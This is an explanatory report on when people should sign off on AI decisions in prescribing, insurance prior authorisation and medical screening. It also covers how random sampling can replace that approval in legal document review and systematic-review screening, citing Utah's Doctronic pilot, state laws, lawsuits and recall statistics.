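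The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing argued that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the normal standard of care. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also denied any financial interest, reminded the Board that its role was advisory, and objected that the Board's members had not agreed on the letter in a public meeting. Cabrera's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company was taking part in the process as designed.

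The state had a good answer to the immediate danger, provided that physicians' approval catches the AI's mistakes. But the Board objected mainly to renewals without a physician, which the pilot is meant to lead to. Phase One can't settle that objection by itself. The state could have addressed it by publishing the results that would justify Phase Two and giving the Board a say before the change.

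The Board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a clinician who thinks carefully about every renewal, which many busy clinicians don't do. A fair comparison would include hurried approvals and patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

Alan Smith, the Board's chair, told the Associated Press that the message to members had essentially been "no, you don't have a say in it". Relations have since improved. The Office set up a joint working group with the Board, asked for its help with about 40 new proposals, and involved some of its members in developing the Nolla pilot.

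Other critics accept the idea but want stronger conditions. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, wrote that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she worried about the lack of performance data and independent evaluation, and about losing visits at which doctors offer preventive care. She is now on Utah's list of healthcare AI advisers.

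### Does the AI need the patient's medical record?

Critics also pointed out that Doctronic's AI did not have access to patients' full medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require this access. Surescripts, a prescription data network, shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show whether the patient's kidneys are failing, or whether a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. A prescription may also still look active after a hospital has stopped the drug.

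According to the memorandum, ordinary renewals also often happen without this information. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, and telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, supplying either 30 days' worth or the amount last dispensed.

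The Office admits this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, whereas the AI has a text conversation. Long-term records are also most useful in managing chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

The memorandum sets out three options:

- **Require access.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
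- **Encourage access.** Doctronic would recommend sharing the record or, alternatively, booking the appointment. It would ask patients who declined to share the record for their reason, even if they accepted the appointment.
- **Change nothing.**

The Office recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement, arguing that a requirement would exclude the people who most need an easier way to renew prescriptions. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most.

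Neither argument is very strong. Under the strict option, people without a regular doctor could still use the service by accepting the free appointment, so it would exclude only those who refused or couldn't manage one. The memorandum's own examples of useful laboratory results include kidney function for metformin and blood pressure drugs, and liver enzymes for statins, and all of these drugs are on Doctronic's list. A better compromise would be to require access to records for drugs like these and only encourage it for the others.

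The Office went partway towards this in the same memorandum. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which also reduces clotting, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs before each renewal, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. Under these rules the AI could still handle routine renewals, but physicians would be involved at fixed intervals even when a patient's answers raised no concern.

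The memorandum also called for removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. The state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office also proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. Its FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

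### TEMPO, a federal trial of early access

The FDA has begun a similar pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), which gives selected makers of digital health devices early access to patients in return for data. They can offer their devices to patients before the agency has authorised them for the intended use. On 22 July 2026 the FDA (2026) named Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, as the first participant.

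Dexcom's Glucose Health Program is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and to give patients and clinicians data and AI-generated guidance about diet and blood sugar. The FDA will continue to evaluate the product during the pilot, and Dexcom has to collect, monitor and report data on how the product performs in real use. The agency plans to admit up to about ten American manufacturers to the pilot in each of four clinical areas.

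The first device is a much smaller step than Utah's because it informs patients and the people caring for them but doesn't prescribe. The FDA's announcement also sets no score that would earn Dexcom more freedom or end its participation.

TEMPO may still produce evidence on whether patients get better, which the Utah pilots have so far lacked. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme for chronic disease that rewards measurable improvements in patients' health instead of paying for each service, so participating companies have a financial reason to measure those improvements. Doctronic's published results cover only whether its physicians agreed with its AI.

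## Keeping a person's signature, above all on refusals

Utah's pilots require a physician's approval only until the AI's record is good enough. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to make that requirement permanent. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies under which AI should only assist physicians, both in treating patients and in deciding what insurance covers. Utah's Medical Licensing Board took a similar position when it called for the suspension of Doctronic's pilot.

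Few laws go that far. Most American laws that require sign-off apply to health insurers, and usually only when the insurer refuses to pay for care.

### Why professional bodies want a signature

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, gives accountability as one reason to keep a person's signature, saying that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability" (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). A physician who approves a dangerous renewal may have to explain it to the patient, a court or a licensing board, so they have a personal reason to check it. When software renews the prescription alone, the company can pay compensation, but perhaps nobody there considered that patient's case.

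Whyte also argues that even routine care requires someone who can notice when a case isn't routine. Trials provide little evidence about whether an AI can do this, because unusual cases seldom appear in them. A condition that affects one person in 5,000 had only about a 15% chance of appearing among the 819 people in IDx-DR's main analysis. A doctor may never have seen the condition either, but can recognise that something doesn't fit and investigate.

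The chairs of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America made a similar argument to the FDA in 2020, writing that autonomous AI "should not be implemented at this time" (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They valued radiologists' ability to use context and spot unexpected findings. But their objection was less absolute than the AMA's. RAPS (2020) quotes them as doubting that the FDA could assure safety "without more rigorous testing, surveillance, and other oversight mechanisms", which implies that enough testing and surveillance could change their minds. By January 2024, a joint statement from several radiology societies included ways to assess whether a tool might be suitable for autonomous use (Imaging Technology News, 2024). The Australian and New Zealand radiologists' college still asks its members to supervise AI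 closely.

Whyte also argues that, at scale, even a small error rate can harm many people. By itself this is a weak argument, because a thousand doctors with the same error rate would harm just as many. But doctors make different mistakes from one another. Suppose one patient in 500 takes a combination of drugs that a renewal system fails to recognise as dangerous. Over 50,000 renewals, the system would wrongly approve all 100 of those patients' requests. If the requests went to several hundred doctors instead, and one doctor in ten didn't know about the combination, about ten patients would get the wrong answer. The doctors would also make mistakes that the software wouldn't, so they may not be safer overall. But a single software fault can do a lot of damage before anybody notices it, though the maker can then correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with several hundred doctors.

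Patient advocates have asked for disclosure, which is slightly different from sign-off. Grace Cordovano told the FDA's digital health advisers that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know when AI was used in decisions or communications about their care, according to MedTech Dive. "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care," she said. A clinic could tell patients where it uses AI and still let the AI act alone. But disclosure matters for sign-off, because a patient who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to ask for a person.

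An August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, makes the opposing case. According to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the article argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. It also argues that keeping a doctor in the loop may make care worse, and predicts that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Whyte replied that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. That concedes a lot, because if reading a retinal photograph is only a test, the AMA's argument doesn't obviously apply to IDx-DR and mainly concerns treatment decisions.

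Sign-off can do what the AMA wants only if the person signing catches a useful share of the AI's errors. At a minimum, that person needs information the AI didn't supply. The AMA describes a case in which an AI bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify it.

### What European and American law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment count as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it. These duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028, a year later than the Act originally set.

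None of this amounts to sign-off. A hospital could probably comply by having a trained radiologist monitor an autonomous system and intervene when something looks wrong. The Act requires approval of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

European data protection law comes closer to requiring a person's involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to fund an operation would almost certainly qualify, and clearing a mammogram probably would. Exceptions for decisions that use health data generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public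 interest. A person who consents can still demand human intervention and contest the result. So a screening programme could let an AI clear mammograms alone if women explicitly agreed, as long as a radiologist was available to anyone who asked for one.

A token signature does not avoid Article 22. According to European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to an insurer whose doctors nearly always follow the software.

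In the United States, states decide who may prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if a state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Doctronic has only the state's permission, so its AI would not qualify under the bill. The bill went to a House committee, where a 2023 version had expired, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

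Illinois has moved in the opposite direction. Since August 2025, it has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that an AI generates. This is full sign-off, like the British rule on X-ray reports, and it applies whatever the AI recommends.

### How an insurer's software handles a request

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before providing a treatment or test. The insurer's main question is whether the care is medically necessary. Suppose a doctor requests an MRI scan for a patient with back pain. A typical automated system would work roughly like this:

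1. The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and the scan, usually with notes from the patient's visits.
2. The software checks that the patient is insured and that the plan covers the scan.
3. It searches the notes for facts that the insurer's criteria mention. For back pain, the criteria might ask for six weeks of physiotherapy or painkillers first, with an exception for warning signs such as new weakness in a leg.
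4. If the request meets the criteria, the software approves it, sometimes within seconds.
5. If it doesn't, or the notes are unclear, the request goes to a nurse, who can approve it or ask for more records. A physician decides whether to refuse.

If the physician refuses, the patient's doctor can ask to discuss the case, and the patient can appeal, first to the insurer and then usually to an outside reviewer.

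In this arrangement the AI cannot refuse a request itself, but it can still cause a refusal. Suppose the patient's doctor mentioned leg weakness in a long note and the AI missed it. If the AI also writes the summary that the insurer's physician reads, the physician will see an ordinary case of back pain and may refuse the scan. The insurer can guard against this by giving the physician the original notes and enough time to read them.

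Other tools predict how much care a patient will need. For example, software can estimate a nursing home patient's discharge date by comparing them with similar earlier patients. The insurer may then stop paying around that date, which limits the patient's care based on what the average patient needed.

### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has been a model for similar rules. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool may not base its determination solely on group data, a rule that helps prevent patients from being judged as if they were average. Insurers must also periodically review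 the tool's performance and allow the state to inspect the tool.

The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can automate them. It does cover "delay"; otherwise, an AI forbidden to refuse could keep requesting more documents until the doctor gave up.

Other states have passed similar laws, with differences in wording that could decide a lawsuit.

| Law | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
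| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each refusal on medical necessity and use independent judgement |

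Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, since a physician who adds a brief reason to the software's recommendation could argue that the AI was not the sole basis. Texas's rule is much stricter if courts read "partly" literally. Arizona's rule focuses on what the physician does and forbids relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This seems the most useful approach, although regulators will find independent judgement hard to verify.

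State laws like these generally don't bind health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, and such plans cover most Americans insured through work. Federal rules require those plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a refusal based on medical judgement, but not when they first refuse. Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, to have a physician or another suitable professional review a refusal on medical necessity before issuing it.

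Traditional Medicare, which had seldom used prior authorisation, began testing it with AI in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, runs for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies review the requests and may use AI, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a service doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Providers can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like. They can also skip prior authorisation and have the claim reviewed before payment.

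WISeR pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, with adjustments for performance. The clinician who signs a refusal therefore works for a company that earns money from refusals. That clinician's signature protects the patient less than one from the patient's own doctor, and Medicare has to rely on audits and resubmissions to expose bad refusals. The AMA wants regular audits of all such tools, including whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind each refusal.

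### Lawsuits and reversal rates

The main lawsuits began before these laws took effect. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the insurer used the tool's predictions to override doctors and cut off payment. UnitedHealth says the tool guides planning and doesn't make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

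In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court could consider whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether each patient needed more care.

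The dispute over Cigna shows that a doctor's signature may not mean the doctor made the decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims because the test didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine care. Patients sued in California, where the law already required a physician's decision, and the argument was about whether signing in a batch counts as one.

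The patients suing UnitedHealth also alleged that nH Predict has an error rate above 90%, because insurers or judges reversed more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed. That reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all refusals, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the same complaint, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

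The same difficulty affects the national figures. KFF, a health research organisation, reported in January 2026 that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. That was 7.7% of the total, up from 6.4% in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed about 81% of those, or about 9% of all refusals. Roughly 88% of refusals were never tested on appeal. A reversal may also reflect new documents rather than a mistake.

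A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department published a review of 250 refusals by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, drawn from one week in June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but it still means roughly one refusal in eight was wrong under those rules.

None of these figures separates refusals that began with an AI from those that didn't, so they can't show whether software has made insurers' decisions better or worse. Since March 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer to publish their refusal and reversal rates each year. The rules don't require these reports to separate AI decisions, but adding that would be a fairly easy improvement.

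### When approvals are the dangerous decisions

A human check is worth requiring when

*e* × *s* × *h* > *c*

where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *s* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer would catch, *h* is the harm that each one would do, and *c* is the cost of a review, including the delay. In insurance, this usually favours checking refusals. Take 1,000 requests, of which the software would approve 920 and refuse 80. If 13% of the refusals and 5% of the approvals were wrong (the second figure is invented), a perfect reviewer would find an error in about one refusal in eight but only one approval in 20. A wrong refusal may also leave someone without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

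Automatic approval is also fairly safe here because the patient's own doctor has already examined the patient and judged the treatment necessary. An automatic approval lets a qualified person's decision stand, whereas a refusal overrides it.

When an AI renews a prescription, no such doctor is behind the approval. Somebody prescribed the drug originally, perhaps a year ago, but the AI may be the only one to consider whether the patient should still take it. Adopting the insurers' rule, which requires sign-off only on refusals, would change almost nothing in Utah, because Doctronic's AI already sends the patients it won't approve to a physician. Based on figures from the first five months, the rule would let the other 72 of every 100 requests through without a physician reading them, including about two that neither reviewing physician thought the AI had justified.

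Prescribing therefore needs the opposite rule, at least for drugs that can do serious harm. Wrong refusals still matter, since a patient who runs out of an antidepressant or a blood thinner can become very ill, but a prompt handover to a physician deals with most of that risk. Insurance has exceptions too, because unnecessary surgery can injure a patient and the surgeon who requests it may have a financial interest in operating. For those procedures, there is a reasonable case for having an independent clinician review approvals as well.

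Screening is harder to fit into either rule. Clearing a patient resembles a refusal because it ends their care for the time being, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. If harm were the only concern, people should sign off negative results. But negative results are common and rarely wrong, so *e* is small, and specialists are scarce, so *c* is large. At the Bangladeshi eye clinic, finding five or six probable misses would have taken 331 checks.

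### Who is liable

A signature also affects whom an injured patient can sue. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama case over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company may therefore want a doctor to sign in order to protect itself, even if the doctor adds little.

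Hanhart and colleagues call IDx's acceptance of liability exceptional, because most AI vendors disclaim it. They describe the clinicians who are left responsible as "liability sinks", meaning people who answer for decisions over which they had little control. IDx's arrangement suits its product, because a primary care doctor who can't judge a retinal photograph can't catch the AI's mistakes and would be unwise to accept liability for them. Paying for missed cases also gives IDx a reason to look for them.

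According to Nolan, Doctronic has a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI, and the company says the policy holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But insurance pays only if somebody is liable, and Doctronic's terms of service once disclaimed liability for malpractice. Patients need both the policy and a company that accepts responsibility.

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require physicians to use a particular product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's liability framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that pass the cost of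 a claim to someone else.

This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's argument for sign-off. If physicians must approve decisions because somebody has to answer for them, a law that excuses the physician removes part of the reason for the approval. The two positions are compatible if physicians remain liable for errors they could reasonably have caught and companies become liable for the rest. But then the physician's signature doesn't make anyone accountable for hidden faults in the software or its data, and the company has to protect patients against those.

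The provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible, Vaidya reports, but the agency could do so only in part. It can require makers to test and monitor their products, but state courts mostly decide who compensates an injured patient. FDA authorisation sometimes affects those cases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, but it had allowed such claims over 510(k) devices in 1996. Since nearly all authorised AI devices came through 510(k), patients can usually still sue the makers. AdvaMed, the device makers' main trade group, accepts monitoring of risky products but opposes extra burdens that aren't based on risk, according to Bettelheim.

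The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely. Makers also remain liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control, and they cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the patient.

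## Random checks of finished work in place of approval

Lawyers also sign for decisions they haven't made themselves, but one signature can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions. In the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other has properly requested, and a lawyer signs to certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response. The rule has never required the lawyer to read every document, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out.

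Many document reviewers conclude that nobody has to approve each decision if someone checks a random sample of the finished batch before anyone relies on it. They have good reason to doubt that people reading every document would do better. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 study in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. In later research, people who read the documents missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant ones. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells review software.

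### How software sorts the documents

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, uses a model to predict which documents fit the other side's request. In its older form, it works like this:

1. Lawyers label a starting set of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The model learns from these labels and scores every other document.
3. Lawyers compare the scores with their own labels on a separate random set, and train the model further until the two agree well enough.
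4. The team chooses a cut-off. People read the documents above it, and nobody reads the ones below it.
5. A reviewer reads a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software discarded.

A newer form, continuous active learning, trains the software during the review. The software keeps sending reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents and learns from each decision. The team stops when few of the latest documents are relevant, and discards those still unread.

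In both forms, the AI acts alone only when it discards a document, much as an X-ray system clears only the images it rates most likely to be normal. American courts have accepted this since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). In England, business court rules require parties with more than 50,000 documents to consider such software, according to PLC Magazine's *Using AI disclosure roundtable discussion* (2026).

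Generative AI can also take over the reading above the cut-off. A lawyer describes the relevant documents in written instructions, and the model labels each document and gives its reasons. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the instructions on about 1,000 random documents before running the model on the whole collection, and usually sampling again afterwards. If the instructions, the model or the collection changes, the team may need to repeat the test. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared such a tool with human reviewers' decisions in one large review and found a recall of 89% and a precision, or positive predictive value, of 85%.

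In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a California antitrust case, LinkedIn let Relativity's generative tool make the final relevance decision on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. DLA Piper (2026) calls the court's June 2026 order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. However, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the plaintiffs never challenged the AI's role, so the judge did not have to rule on it.

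### Counting what the software missed

Suppose a team has found 8,800 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 unread. A lawyer reads 1,500 of the discards, chosen at random, and finds three relevant ones. That is 0.2% of the sample, so the team estimates that it missed 0.2% of 100,000, or 200. Its estimated recall is:

8,800 / (8,800 + 200) = 97.8%

But three is a small number, so another sample of 1,500 might easily have contained one or six. The 95% confidence interval for the share of discarded documents that are relevant runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or between 41 and 584 missed documents. Recall could therefore be from about 94% to 99.5%.

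Lawyers call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion". Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the team found, so an elusion of 0.2% does not imply a recall of 99.8%. The same sample would imply a much lower recall if the team had found only 300 relevant documents.

| | 8,800 found | 300 found |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the sample of 1,500 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated number missed | 200 | 200 |
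| Estimated recall | 98% | 60% |
| Range after allowing for sampling error | 94% to 99.5% | 34% to 88% |

Even a sample with no relevant documents does not prove that none were missed. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the share of relevant documents at about three divided by the sample size, so a sample of 1,500 with none could still leave up to 200 missed. That would hardly matter if the team had found 8,800 relevant documents, but if it had found 300, it could have missed two in five of the total.

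Precise estimates require a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues calculate that measuring recall to within 5 percentage points can require a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 2% of the collection is relevant, someone would have to read about 19,000 documents to find that many.

### Mistakes outside the discards

The calculation above assumes that the people who read the other documents labelled them correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an e-discovery consultant who advises plaintiffs, uses an invented review of five million documents to show how much this assumption can matter.

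| | Read and kept | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A team that sampled only the unread documents would estimate a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. The other two samples show that people rejected 300,000 relevant documents. True recall is closer to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

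The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in an experiment that Cameron describes in *Gen AI TAR*. It ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. In one, 24 people using continuous active learning spent 1,123 hours on the review. A sample of their discards contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100%. A legal expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing how either review had labelled them, and judged 73 relevant. The team's recall on those 73 was 64%. Reviewers had probably seen most of the missing documents and rejected them.

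The other review used Relativity's generative tool and 18 hours of one lawyer's time. Its recall was 88%, but it flagged more irrelevant documents. Because there were only 73 relevant documents, the confidence intervals are wide (roughly 78% to 93% for the AI and 53% to 74% for the team), but they don't overlap.

The expert was not a perfect reference standard either. After seeing the AI's reasons, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. If he was right the second time, his first reading had missed about 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron points out that no second expert checked these changes, so the AI may have persuaded him to make mistakes.

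Courts have ordered a better sampling design. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, magistrate judge Gilbert (2018) required a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had kept, 500 that people had read and rejected, and 2,000 that nobody had read. A lawyer who knew the case had to judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The order applied nearly the same test to a review done entirely by people, with 2,500 documents from the rejected pile. The test therefore measured the result of the whole process, whether people or software had made each decision. Judges in two later cases, one involving Uber and the other insulin prices, rejected plans to sample only the discarded documents and required the broader design.

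### How much recall is enough

Gilbert's order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. Recall rates in other cases fall in or near that range. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) describes *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, in which a first review reached 68.5% and the plaintiff demanded more. The defendant continued until it reached about 85%, at a cost of about $600,000. The court found this reasonable, refused to order further review and made the plaintiff pay the defendant's TAR costs. In an antitrust case over diisocyanates, chemicals used to make polyurethane, a court-appointed special master accepted recall rates of 74% to 89%.

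No statute or rule sets a minimum recall. The federal rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the case, so a dispute over a large sum may justify a higher target than a routine employment claim. A single number would also be a poor measure, because recall counts every document equally. Missing one incriminating email could lead to the wrong decision in a case, but it would lower recall far less than missing 1,000 copies of a newsletter, which may do no harm.

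Careful courts therefore look at what kind of documents the sample turned up as well as how many. In the diisocyanates case, the special master found that the missed documents mostly resembled ones the defendants had already found, so further searching would add little. But some defendants had stopped when 15% or 19% of the latest documents they had reviewed were still relevant. The special master told them to continue at least until the share fell to 10% and the new documents were no longer valuable enough to justify the effort. The special master acknowledged that recall is a poor guide to whether a search has found very rare documents. A random sample will almost certainly miss a lone incriminating email too.

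High recall can also be a sign of a bad review. In a case over airline fares, one defendant reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%. The plaintiffs checked the sample and found that recall was actually 97.4% and precision 16.7%, so about five of every six documents they had received were irrelevant. The court gave them more time to review the documents.

The plaintiffs could correct those figures only because the agreed procedure entitled them to see the sample results. LinkedIn's opponents, who had no such right, asked for its elusion estimates and error rates. The judge refused because the parties' agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) explains that the court treated the request as "discovery on discovery", which a party can obtain only by pointing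 to a specific deficiency. ComplexDiscovery notes that this creates a difficulty because only the side that did the review has the data to measure what it missed.

Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. Courts have long disagreed about how much a party must reveal. The *Broiler Chicken* order required the most disclosure. Each side had to hand over its recall estimate, the label of every sampled document and a copy of each relevant document found in the sample, unless it was privileged.

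That order is a much stronger substitute for approval than the arrangement in *Schulte*, because a company reviewing its own documents has little reason to look hard for ones that would hurt it, while its opponent has a strong reason to find them. The order also adds little work, since 3,000 documents would have been about 1.5% of LinkedIn's collection.

### Screening studies for medical reviews

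Researchers who summarise medical evidence demand much higher recall, because missing one large trial could change their conclusion. In a systematic review, they try to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine the results. They search databases with broad terms, then screen thousands of titles and abstracts, usually with two people checking each one.

Cochrane, the largest producer of these reviews, uses a classifier that discards records unread if they are very unlikely to describe a randomised trial. Its search specialists insisted on a recall of at least 99%, even if that meant saving less work. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developers met this requirement. They trained the classifier on 280,620 records that volunteers had labelled. They then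 ran it on another 49,025, of which 1,587 described randomised trials, and set the cut-off at the score that kept 99% of those trials. At that setting the classifier discarded 58% of the records. Only about one in 12 of the records it kept described a trial, but people would screen everything it kept anyway.

The final test used 44,007 studies from published Cochrane reviews. The classifier kept 43,783 (99.5%) and missed 224, which affected 178 of 4,296 reviews. Older studies were much more likely to be missed, probably because their abstracts described the methods less clearly. The researchers did not examine whether the missed studies would have changed any review's conclusions.

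This result depended on sending records with very short titles or abstracts to people, because they give the classifier too little text to judge. When Thomas and colleagues made the classifier decide those records as well, recall fell to 93.8%, which they call unacceptable. Even with those records left to people, the classifier spared volunteers from checking 185,039 of 449,480 records in 2018.

Cochrane tested the classifier against known trials instead of a sample of the records it discarded, which makes sense when recall is this high. At the chosen cut-off, only about one discarded record in 1,800 described a trial, so a person would have to read more than 5,000 to find three. However, the test included only studies that earlier review authors had found. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same badly described trials, the real recall is lower than 99.5%.

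Deciding whether a study is a randomised trial is also easier than deciding whether it answers a particular review's question. Language models can now attempt the harder task. In its developers' 2025 evaluation, one such system, otto-SR, screened with a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for the usual pair of human reviewers, and almost the same specificity. The developers then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. In the typical review it wrongly excluded no studies and found two that the original authors had probably missed. The new analyses changed whether a result was statistically significant in three of the 12 reviews, so the choice of screener can affect the findings doctors read.

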